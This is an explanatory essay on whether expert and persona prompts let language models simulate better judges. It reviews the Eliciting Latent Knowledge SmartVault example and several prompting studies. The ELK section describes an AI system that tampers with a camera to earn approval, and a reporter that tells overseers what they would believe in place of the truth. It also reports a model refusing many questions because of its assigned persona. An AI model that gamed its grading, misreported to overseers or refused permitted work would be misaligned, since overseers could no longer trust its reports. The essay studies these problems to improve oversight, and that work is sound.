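# Expert and persona prompts as evidence on whether language models can simulate better judges

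## What it would mean for a model to simulate a better judge

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. The people who wrote that text include physicists, schoolchildren, novelists, cranks and people arguing on web forums, so a user can ask for an answer in the manner of a particular kind of speaker, or persona. The simplest way is to open the prompt (the text the user supplies) with a line such as "You are an expert physicist". Such a line, with no facts or method added, is called an expert label.

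Whether personas change the quality of answers matters in practice to users and in theory to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train models partly by having people grade or compare answers, then making the kind that is graded well more common. The overseer, the person or system whose judgments decide whether an output counts as good, therefore sets the standard, and any mistakes in those judgments become part of it. If a model could simulate a better judge, one who is right more often than the average person whose judgments are in the data, developers might get a higher standard without having to find such a person. Experiments with expert, careful and truthful personas are the closest available test of that idea. Most of the expert prompts in them barely change accuracy, but the implications of that result are not obvious.

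### Honest answers and predicted answers

The essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a developer who trains one model both to make money and to answer questions about the world. If the model buys a stock because it expects a merger, its owner would like to hear about the merger. The developer trains the question-answering on questions that people can answer reliably, using their answers as examples, and hopes the model will learn to answer honestly, as well as it can. But predicting how a human would answer is also a natural thing to learn. The two policies can agree on every training question, but they differ on questions that no person could have answered alone, which are the ones the developer wanted help with.

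Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond using machinery operated by an AI system. The system's predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next. People grade such videos, a model learns to predict their grades, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will earn a good grade. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the video.

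The camera can show what looks like a diamond after the real one is gone, so actions that swap in a fake or tamper with the camera can earn the same grade as actions that stop the thief. But to predict what the camera will show after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter to the predictor, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They imagine training the reporter on simple scenes, where people can be sure what happened, and then ask how it would answer in complicated ones.

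The reporter could turn out to be a direct translator, which reads the predictor's internal state and converts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The reporter could also be a human simulator, which takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a robber has taken it and hacked the camera so that the video is identical. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

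The two reporters give the same answers about simple scenes, because a person watching a simple scene is right about it. But once the people who label the scenes make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake, over the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly. A model that already predicts people for some other purpose can also reuse that machinery, whereas it may need new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. *teaching ml to answer questions honestly* sketches a way to repair the training process, partly by making the labelling more complex, but presents it as work in progress.

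Christiano and colleagues count a training method as broken if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so none of the above is a forecast. According to *a naive alignment strategy*, many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect that sufficiently capable models will generalise toward honesty, while many alignment researchers doubt that the whole approach can work.

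### Choosing a better human to simulate

Training may produce a human simulator anyway, so it matters a lot which human it simulates. A reporter that simulates a casual viewer will say the diamond is safe whenever the picture looks fine, but one that simulates someone who has studied the camera's software and has time to check it will report more of the thefts. This is why it is appealing to simulate an idealized overseer, a human judge with more knowledge, time and care than the people who supplied the labels.

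There is plenty of room to improve on real judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability, that they are biased, and that they may vary a great deal in how well they answer questions. The way they are asked may matter too, since a person's preference between two options may be a better guide after they have heard an argument about them.

Christiano and colleagues consider several versions of the better judge. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover. A human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of those, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer will get this scene wrong, and training will penalize the error. But training need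 not make the reporter honest, because it could do just as well by simulating a very thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulated better judge works for attacks that a human could have devised, but it fails when the AI system exploits some fact about transistors that no human has learned.

The report also considers using AI assistants to teach people more about transistors, and it makes the generous assumption that the assistants are honest and helpful. The remaining objection is that gradient descent (the automatic adjustment of a model's weights to reduce its errors) and human science acquire knowledge in different ways, and gradient descent may need far fewer resources for some kinds of knowledge. The predictor could then contain facts that even well-assisted humans had not discovered with comparable resources.

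The proposal most similar to an expert prompt came from entrants to the Alignment Research Center's prize competition, who suggested training a model on judgments from a series of increasingly careful overseers. Let H(1) be a quick human judgment, H(2) a more careful one, and so on up to H(N), the most careful that people can feasibly produce. The entrants hoped that a model trained on the whole series would generalize to the truth, or at least to H(K) for some enormous K. The Alignment Research Center replied that the model might instead generalize only to some H(M), a judgment more careful than any in the data that still misses certain kinds of tampering. Labeling each judgment with its number n would let a user request a specific level, but the model would then learn how judgments vary with n in the existing data. A level that the data-collection process could never have produced falls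 outside that pattern, and the most likely explanation for such a label may be that it was a mistake.

These are worst-case arguments, and they don't rule out the modest version of the idea. A simulated judge who catches most tampering is more useful than one who catches little. The objections to H(M) and to unheard-of values of n apply to a judge better than anyone in the data, and hardly at all to one who resembles the best people in it.

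### Three grades of better judge

"Better" needs a scale. The least ambitious target is a judge better than the average source in the training data. The data include writing by many such people, so a model only has to favor their judgments over everyone else's.

Simulating a judge as good as the best source is harder. The model must have learned what the best people would answer, including on questions they never wrote about. It must also distinguish them from people who only sound authoritative, even though a real doctor and a confident fake one can write in much the same style.

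A model could also be asked to simulate a judge better than everyone whose text it was trained on, in which case it would have nobody to copy. Such a judge would be needed to catch tampering that no human could detect. Some alignment researchers hope that the right prompt will get future models to simulate a truthful superhuman speaker, which would also require surpassing every human source.

Experiments mostly provide evidence about the two less ambitious targets, because a researcher has to know the right answer to score a model's answer, and usually an expert supplied it. A model that gets full marks on a medical exam has matched the people who wrote the exam, but this is little evidence about whether it could judge well on questions they could not answer. Evidence about the less ambitious targets still matters for the ambitious one, since a model that cannot be steered toward good judges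 in its data is unlikely to surpass them.

### How a context selects a speaker

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how one program comes to represent many speakers. To continue a story in which David has to decide whether to recommend Linda for a job he secretly wants, a base model, which is trained only to predict text, needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs the method of multiplication. Training on prediction therefore rewards the model for representing speakers, including their errors and ignorance, as well as facts.

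Conditioning means changing what a model predicts by changing its context or its weights. Changing the context is called prompting. Early developers could turn a base model into a rough assistant by giving it a transcript of earlier conversations (fourteen in one case) in which an assistant had been helpful, followed by the user's new request. The most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Changing the weights is called fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples or feedback. An assistant model has been fine-tuned to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Marks and colleagues treat this training, too, as a way of selecting a character, the Assistant, from those the base model can already produce.

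Developers train assistant models by rewarding accurate, thoughtful answers and discouraging inaccurate ones. Even without a persona in its prompt, an assistant model is therefore already conditioned in roughly the direction that an expert label is supposed to push it. A base model has not had this training, so the same expert label could affect the two quite differently.

A simulated character also cannot know more than the model that produces it. Marks and colleagues draw a comparison with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have known this was false and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it. If the author believed it, making the character a chemistry professor would not correct the error. Similarly, changing a language model's persona might remove errors of the first kind, but not errors that come from gaps in the model's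 own knowledge.

It is not settled how far this account holds. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the essay, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave. It expresses less confidence that personas fully explain that behavior, or will remain a good explanation as training after the text-prediction stage grows longer and more intensive.

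### The mixture formula

The idea that a context selects a speaker has a simple mathematical form. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) supplied the groundwork. In its theory, a model trained on text from many hidden sources learns to infer from its context which hidden concept is at work, and predicts accordingly. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, applied the same reasoning to personas. Written as a sum over kinds of speaker, their formula is

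$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, s)$$

Here x is the context, including the question, a is a possible answer, and s is a kind of speaker. For each kind of speaker, the formula multiplies the probability of that speaker given the context by the probability that the speaker would give the answer, then adds up the products. The answer can also be a verdict, such as "this plan is safe", so the formula covers judges as well as people taking an exam.

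A worked case shows how much a prompt could achieve. Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker. Laypeople are right 40% of the time and experts 90%. If w is the probability that the model assigns to experts, and the model draws its answers in proportion to the probabilities, its accuracy is

$$0.9\,w + 0.4\,(1 - w) = 0.4 + 0.5\,w$$

Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on simulating laypeople and 20% on simulating experts, and is right 50% of the time. If a few words of context raise the experts' share to 90%, the model's accuracy rises to 85%.

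Now suppose that earlier training has already raised the experts' share to 95%. The model is then right 87.5% of the time without a persona. A cue that raises the experts' share to 98% would improve accuracy by 1.5 points, to 89%. A perfect cue could add only 2.5 points, because the experts are right 90% of the time. A perfect cue for laypeople would lower the model's accuracy by 47.5 points. So a model may respond strongly to personas and still gain almost nothing from an expert one.

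A cue moves the probabilities further the more strongly it separates experts from laypeople. By Bayes' rule, the odds on experts after the cue equal the odds before it multiplied by how likely the cue is in experts' text, divided by how likely it is in laypeople's. Going from 20% to 90% means moving the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, so the cue has to be 36 times as likely in experts' text as in laypeople's. The bare label "expert" may well fall far short of that, because anybody can write the word.

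Choi and Li found that showing a model examples of a persona worked better than naming the persona. They used 99 personas, mostly character traits and opinions, and asked models whether they would make various statements. The score was the share of yes-or-no replies that matched the persona. A small chat version of Llama-2, from 2023, scored 65.5% with no persona instruction. Telling it to assume the named persona lowered the score to 53.9%, and adding a one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%. Three example statements with their answers, picked at random from the persona's training statements, gave 79.7%. Three examples chosen by a likelihood ratio gave 88.1%. To choose them, Choi and Li fine-tuned a copy of the model on the persona and took the statements to which the copy assigned a much higher probability than the original did. Small models of that age are a weak guide to current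 ones, and matching a persona's opinions is different from being right. Still, the results suggest that a model may be able to simulate a persona even when naming it in the prompt fails.

The 90% in the example is the accuracy of the experts as the model simulates them, so if the model has not learned the chemistry, its simulated chemist will lack that knowledge too. Many experiments also record only the model's single most probable answer, so measured accuracy may jump where the formula changes smoothly. A cue can shift a lot of probability toward experts without changing the most probable answer, or shift very little and change it.

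### What an experiment has to include

An informative experiment first needs a no-persona baseline, in which the same model answers the same question without a persona. The 85% in the example above would suggest that the expert cue helped a lot if the model scored 50% without it, but hurt slightly if the model scored 87.5%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on the baseline. Models were given examples of one evaluator's past judgments and then predicted that evaluator's judgments of new pairs of responses. Each model also judged the pairs without examples or an evaluator persona, to establish its default judgments. The simulated evaluators were much more accurate than chance, which was one in three, but not significantly more accurate than a rule that always predicts the evaluator's most frequent label.

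*PERSONAJUDGE* scores a simulation against the evaluator's own labels, whether or not those labels are correct. This suits its goal of simulating individual people, but it would not reveal a better judge. A simulation that corrected an evaluator's mistake would score lower, just as the direct translator does in the vault example. To test whether a persona improves judgment, researchers need correct answers that do not depend on the simulated person's opinion.

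Researchers also need some measure of what the model can do at its best. A model's headroom is the gap between how well it answers by default and the best it could answer with what it knows. In the worked example, headroom is 40 points for the model that starts with mostly laypeople and 2.5 for the one that starts with mostly experts. Researchers can't measure headroom directly in a real model, but they can estimate it by fine-tuning the model on correct answers, showing it good examples, or giving it room to reason, and seeing how high its score goes. The estimate is rough because these methods may miss some of what the model can do, and extra training or reasoning can also add ability that wasn't there before. Without an estimate of headroom, a small effect is hard to interpret. A one-point gain is a large share of 2.5 points of headroom, but if the headroom is 40 points, the same gain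 means that the cue hardly worked.

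## The first impersonation experiments, 2021 to 2023

Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely in the text a model learned from. For example, the largest version of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which plenty of people have written. GPT-3 also gave 14812 for 1241 × 123, about a tenth of the right answer, but few people would write that, and the model made the error because it had not learned to multiply. A change of persona might remove imitative falsehoods, since some people make them and others don't.

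### TruthfulQA and Professor Smith

Lin and colleagues collected such errors by writing questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. They tested the questions on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used what they had learned from the test to write 380 more, without first trying these on the model. The full set of 817 questions covers 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

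They graded the answers themselves, without seeing which model or prompt had produced them. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false claims, so "I have no comment" was truthful. They graded separately whether the answer was informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave answers that were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

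Larger models were less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 37.0% of the questions and the largest to 20.4%. In GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, the share fell from 43.6% for the smallest to 26.8% for the largest. Lin and colleagues think the main reason is that larger models are better at learning what people write, including misconceptions. But small models also scored well by saying nothing of substance. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror." The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was slightly higher for the largest GPT-3 (18.2%) than for the smallest (14.2%).

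The questions were selected partly to defeat the largest GPT-3, so its low score might have come from odd phrasing. To check, Lin and colleagues turned each question into an ordinary one by changing one to three words, so that a question about where fortune cookies originated became one about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Paraphrases of the original questions produced much the same falsehoods, and GPT-Neo/J got worse with size even though nobody had filtered the questions against it. These results are good evidence that misconceptions caused many of the errors, but weaker evidence of headroom, because GPT-3 may not have known the true answer to every question it answered with a myth.

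The default prompt opened with six trivia questions and their answers. The "helpful" prompt used the same six but presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who had been told to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt gave three sample answers from a conspiracy theorist. Two other prompts presented the question as part of an online chat or a blog post. All the results below are for the largest GPT-3 model.

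| Prompt | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trivia answers (default) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Question alone | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Professor Smith | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

The professor prompt nearly tripled the default prompt's truthfulness score, but mostly because the model declined to answer more often. Truthful but uninformative answers rose from about 2% of the total to about 37%. If the model had declined at random, answers that were both truthful and informative would have fallen from 18.2% to about 12%, but they rose to 21.4%. It must therefore have withheld some answers that would have been wrong, corrected some, or both. Selective abstention is useful in a judge, but there is no sign that the professor prompt drew out more knowledge,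 since the anonymous chat user prompt and the question alone both produced slightly more truthful and informative answers. The conspiracy theorist prompt produced fewer than half as many as the question alone.

Conditioning could also change how model size affected truthfulness. Anthropic trained a prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless answers into the weights of its models. Truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of the test then rose with size among the largest models. Lin and colleagues report that without this step, Anthropic's models got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

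### Children, bird experts and exam takers

By 2023 most persona experiments used assistant models. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with Vicuna-13B, an open model fine-tuned on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. They also ran two of their three tasks on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Their prompts began with "If you were a" followed by a persona, and they tried five rewordings to check that the results did not depend on that phrase.

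In the first task the model chose between two slot machines ten times. Each machine had its own average payout, and the prompt listed what each had paid so far. The personas were people aged 2, 4, 7, 13 and 20, and a further analysis included ages up to 60. Older personas won more up to age 20, but age made no significant difference beyond that. In a regression on ages 2 to 20, the coefficient for age was 0.17, compared with 0.63 for the number of turns played. Salewski and colleagues repeated the task with the larger Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and got a coefficient of 0.26 for age.

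They also analyzed how the personas chose, with the model

$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi(\beta_1 V + \beta_2 U)$$

Here V is how much better machine 1 looks on the payouts so far, U is how much more uncertain its average payout is, and Φ converts the total into a probability. A persona with a high β₁ tends to pick the machine that looks better, and one with a high β₂ tends to try the machine it has more to learn about. As the personas' age increased, β₁ rose and β₂ fell, as psychologists have found in children growing up, but both changes were small (0.04 and 0.03). The payouts were new in every game, so the personas differed in how well they made decisions, not just in which facts they recited. Of the early experiments, this one therefore comes closest to testing judgment.

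The second task was MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For a question in high-school computer science, the matched persona was a "high school computer science expert". Salewski and colleagues compared it with experts in other sciences, experts from unrelated fields, and four "neutral" personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. In all four broad areas of the exam, Vicuna did best as the matched expert, next best as an expert in a related subject, and worse as an expert from an unrelated field. The results were published as bar charts without exact figures. Vicuna scored below 50% in every area, compared with 25% for guessing. In subjects where it scored close to guessing, such as formal logic and college chemistry, the ordering did not hold, as one would expect if a persona can only select among what the model has learned.

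GPT-3.5 showed the same ordering of experts, but its neutral personas did about as well as experts in related subjects. The matched expert's title also reveals the topic of the question, which may help regardless of expertise. When Salewski and colleagues switched to MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject for every persona, accuracy rose overall but the ordering remained, so the topic name cannot fully explain it. Adding a word unrelated to expertise ("black", "white", "male" or "female") before an expert's title lowered accuracy in both models.

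The largest differences came from a third task. The models described 200 kinds of birds and 196 kinds of cars in the voice of a persona, and Salewski and colleagues removed the names from the descriptions. A separate program that matches pictures to text then classified photographs using only these descriptions. With GPT-3.5's descriptions, it identified cars correctly about 4% of the time when the persona was 2 years old and 54.9% of the time when the persona was 20. Descriptions by an expert persona in the right field, an ornithologist for birds or a mechanic for cars, worked about twice as well as those by the other expert persona.

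The toddler persona did so badly because its answers left out information the model could provide. GPT-3.5's toddler described a Hummer as "a big car that goes vroom vroom", although the model could give much more detail, as its adult persona showed. Vicuna's 20-year-old persona gave false information, confidently calling the same vehicle a compact SUV made by American Motors. Hummers are large, and a different company, AM General, made this one, as Vicuna's 13-year-old persona had correctly stated.

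### Better than whom?

None of these three tasks included a run without a persona. This is a serious gap, because an expert persona can beat a non-expert one without beating the plain model. The previous section described a model that already simulates mostly experts. If an experiment on that model compared only an expert cue with a perfect layperson cue, it would find a difference of 49 points, but the expert cue would improve on the plain model by only 1.5 points.

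The neutral personas can't substitute for a baseline with no persona. "If you were an average person" tells the model to answer like an average person, and an assistant model may well do worse with that instruction than by default. Similarly, a history expert persona may score low on chemistry because the model is imitating a historian who knows little chemistry. These comparisons show that personas affected accuracy, but not whether the best persona was better than none.

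### Two recipes for better answers

Other researchers in 2023 were trying to improve answers, so they did compare personas with the plain model. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a description of the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. They used GPT-4 to compare these answers with GPT-3.5's ordinary ones on 500 requests. GPT-4 chose the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time.

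As a control, *ExpertPrompting* used a fixed label that told the model to imagine being an expert in the relevant field. Answers averaged about 108 words with or without this label, but 138 words with the custom descriptions, and a model judge may prefer a longer answer whether or not it is more accurate. The custom descriptions also supplied content. The one for a question about the structure of an atom mentions the nucleus, protons, neutrons, and electrons orbiting in shells, which is most of the answer. *ExpertPrompting* therefore tested a persona together with an outline of the content. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured accuracy on reasoning problems instead and found an average gain of about 1%, which was not statistically significant.

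In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on 12 sets of reasoning problems. They told a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that it was, for example, an excellent math teacher, let it reply in character, and placed this exchange before every question. Compared with no persona, accuracy rose on ten sets and stayed about the same on the other two, where it was already above 97%. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words.

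The control varied the role, and its results fit poorly with the idea that the model was drawing on a teacher's expertise. On AQuA, the model scored 63.8% as a teacher, 60.2% as a mathematician, and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer. AQuA has 254 questions, so the mathematician beat the police officer by a single question. All four roles scored higher than the plain model. A careless student scored 51.6% and a "math rookie" 45.3%, but those prompts described the character as making mistakes in math, so the model may just have been following instructions.

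A better explanation for much of the gain is that the role-play got the model to write out its steps. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 tended to answer the last-letter puzzle immediately, whereas in the role of a teacher it went through the words one at a time. Simply adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on that puzzle to 53.2%. On a puzzle about coin flips, the same phrase raised accuracy from 55.2% to 98.8%, while role-play raised it to 89.4%. The role was a coin "that always clearly knows which side of your head is facing". The training data presumably contain very little text written from a coin's point of view, so the model can't have been imitating a well-informed source.

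GPT-3.5 already wrote out its reasoning on AQuA, yet the teacher role raised its score by ten points while "Let's think step by step" did almost nothing, so written steps don't explain the whole gain. Kong and colleagues suggest that the role made the reasoning more effective. They also ruled out prompt length as the cause on the last-letter puzzle, where longer but generic replies from the "teacher" did worse than a short reply about the task. But that short reply restated the task, which could have helped on its own. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) found that accuracy fell when the word "expert" was removed from a role prompt or changed to "amateur", so the word may help when the model also reasons step by step.

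### The state of the early evidence

These weaknesses were common. For *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) searched a large archive of language-processing research, followed up citations, and found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance on a task. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying the version. Some did not test the model without a persona, and at least one used a stronger model to process the persona's responses, which makes any gain hard to attribute to the persona.

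Luz de Araujo and colleagues include *TruthfulQA* among the papers without a no-persona baseline, which seems too harsh. Its appendix gives results for the question alone, and the default prompt contains the same six trivia answers as the Professor Smith prompt, so comparing those two prompts isolates the combined effect of the professor and the instructions fairly well. The comparison can't separate the two effects, which would have required a prompt with the same instructions but no professor.

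The early experiments support the limited claim that a prompt could make the models of that time answer like a more or less accurate speaker. The clearest cases are the conspiracy theorist and toddler personas, which both lowered accuracy. When accuracy rose above the plain model's, the prompt had usually added something besides a persona, such as permission to abstain or a chance to reason in steps. At the end of 2023, it was still an open question whether the word "expert" could raise accuracy by itself.

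## Expert labels on questions with known answers

Three studies published between 2023 and 2025 nearly isolated the effect of the word "expert", using large sets of questions with known answers. Expert labels made little or no difference to accuracy in most comparisons. Personas that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy, and so did some that implied nothing about ability.

### A search through 162 roles

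Companies often begin a chatbot's instructions with the line "You are a helpful assistant". *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023) tested whether another role would produce more correct answers. It covered 162 roles: 112 occupations, such as dentist and banker, and 50 relationships, such as mother and friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the person the model was talking to. The control prompt contained only the question. All the questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions that Salewski and colleagues also used.

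The first version of the study tested three open models, with 1.3 to 11 billion weights, on 2,457 questions and found that roles raised accuracy by at least 20% over the control. But the friend and coworker roles did better on average than the economist and software engineer roles, so expertise probably didn't cause the gain.

The 2024 revision reversed the conclusion and changed the title to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. It tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), on 2,410 questions. Compared with asking the question alone, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. The revision replaced most of the models and changed the prompts, so it is hard to tell which change made the gain disappear.

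Matching the role to the subject helped slightly. A lawyer answering law questions, or a software engineer answering computer science questions, was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than a role from another field. With so much data, this difference was statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce it), but it means only four more correct answers on an exam of 1,000 questions.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether three properties could predict a role's accuracy: how common the word for the role is in books, how similar in meaning the prompt is to the question, and how predictable the prompt is to the model. None predicted accuracy well. The correlation between a role's frequency and its accuracy was no stronger than −0.23 in any model. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.39 in the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and −0.02 in the one with 72 billion.

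The best role might differ from question to question. When Zheng and colleagues used the correct answers to pick a role that had got each question right, accuracy rose well above the control. This is a poor estimate of how much choosing the right role could help, because a model guessing at random would almost certainly get a four-option question right at least once in 162 attempts.

A usable method has to pick the role before anyone knows the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried choosing the role most similar to the question. They also trained a program to identify the question's subject, which it did correctly 78.1% of the time, and then used the role that had done best on other questions in that subject. Another program predicted directly which roles would succeed. Most of these methods were only slightly better than picking a role at random, and on the largest Qwen model they were worse.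 This is a problem for getting better judgments by choosing a persona for each question, because a better judge is most useful on questions without an answer key.

The study was limited to a single collection of exam questions and included no commercial models. "You are a dentist" is also a weak cue, since it doesn't specify a good dentist, and most of the 162 roles had nothing to do with any given question. The next study used much stronger wording.

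### World-class experts and toddlers

In December 2025, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published *Playing Pretend*, a test of the kind of prompt that AI companies recommend in their own guides. The researchers told models that they were a "world-class expert" with deep knowledge of one of eight fields, from physics to history. Three other personas implied little knowledge: a layperson with "no special training in this subject", a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old toddler who believed that the moon is made of cheese.

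One test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. The other was a set of 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

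Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. Repetition matters because models often give different answers to the same question. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, that a model asked a hard question 25 or 30 times may get it right only a few times.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert label significantly raised any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). A child persona should not help with graduate chemistry, and Basil and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of that model. It could also be luck, since in 50 independent comparisons where personas made no difference, the chance of at least one result this extreme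 (p = 0.005) would be about 22%.

On MMLU-Pro, expert labels gave no significant gain in five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was modestly more accurate with all five expert labels reported for this test. The engineering label raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 14.8, while the layperson and toddler personas lowered it. One would expect roughly this pattern from a model that could simulate both better and worse speakers. But the questions cover fields as different as engineering, law and chemistry, and no single expert fits them all, so if all five labels helped, the gain probably didn't depend on specific knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the family, showed no such gain.

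Basil and colleagues then sorted the experts by how closely their field matched each question. For a physics question, a physics expert counted as a match, a math expert as adjacent, and an economics expert as unrelated. On GPQA Diamond, none of these groups did significantly better than the baseline.

The intervals are wide enough that the experiment could have missed a small effect. They extend about six points on either side of the estimate for the engineering expert and about seven for the young child. Asking each question 25 times makes the score on that question more precise, but the two sets still had only 198 and 300 questions. If the other comparisons were about as precise, a label that truly added three points would have reached significance only about one time in six. The study is therefore good evidence against large gains from expert labels in most of these models, but weak evidence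 against small ones.

The baseline used by Basil and colleagues already included a mild persona. They kept GPQA's standard system prompt, which tells the model, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." They therefore measured the effect of adding an expert label to a prompt that already praised the model's intelligence. If such praise helps, the baseline may already have included most of the benefit. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the null result, since the revised study by Zheng and colleagues found no gain over the bare question either. The prompt could also have reduced the losses from the toddler persona, which it contradicts.

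When prompted as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, or 42%, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. If refusals count as wrong answers, refusing that often would cut the accuracy of a model that otherwise gets 60% right to about 35%. A human economist might well decline a chemistry question too, so the refusals suggest that the model adopted the persona, not that it knew any less chemistry. Declining to answer is useful in a judge only if it reflects the limits of what the model actually knows, but here the model declined because of the field it was assigned.

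### Names, colors and niche experts

For *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from three families (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks. The tasks included TruthfulQA, 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, school and competition mathematics, and several kinds of puzzle. The baseline was the same model without a persona.

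Their starting point was that a persona can go wrong in different ways, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. They defined three measures. The first, expertise advantage, compares an expert with the baseline. If M(p, T) is the model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and ∅ stands for no persona, then

$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

Luz de Araujo and colleagues hold that an expert label should either improve a model's performance or leave it unchanged. They don't require an improvement because they think a model should be competent by default.

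Robustness concerns personas that have nothing to do with the task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" for a math problem. It is the worst result among a set I of such personas:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(I, T) = \min_{p \in I} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T)$$

A model scores zero if irrelevant details don't affect its performance. If one name lowers its performance by eight points and none of the others lower it, the model scores −8.

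Fidelity measures how closely performance follows the level of expertise that the persona describes. The researchers rank a set of personas by how well they ought to do, rank them again by how well they did, and compare the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where C is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order and D is the number in the reverse order. Suppose a model scores 52% as an uneducated person, 58% as a person with a primary school education, 61% with a high school education and 60% with a graduate education. Four personas make six pairs. The more educated persona wins in five of them and loses in one, so fidelity is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement would give 1, and a complete reversal −1.

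Fidelity depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 60.1%, 60.2%, 60.4% and 60.3% would also give 0.67, although education would barely change that model's score. To avoid reading too much into such small differences, Luz de Araujo and colleagues resampled the answers 10,000 times and counted a correlation only if its 95% interval excluded zero. Fidelity also leaves out the no-persona baseline, so high fidelity doesn't mean that an expert persona improves on the model's default.

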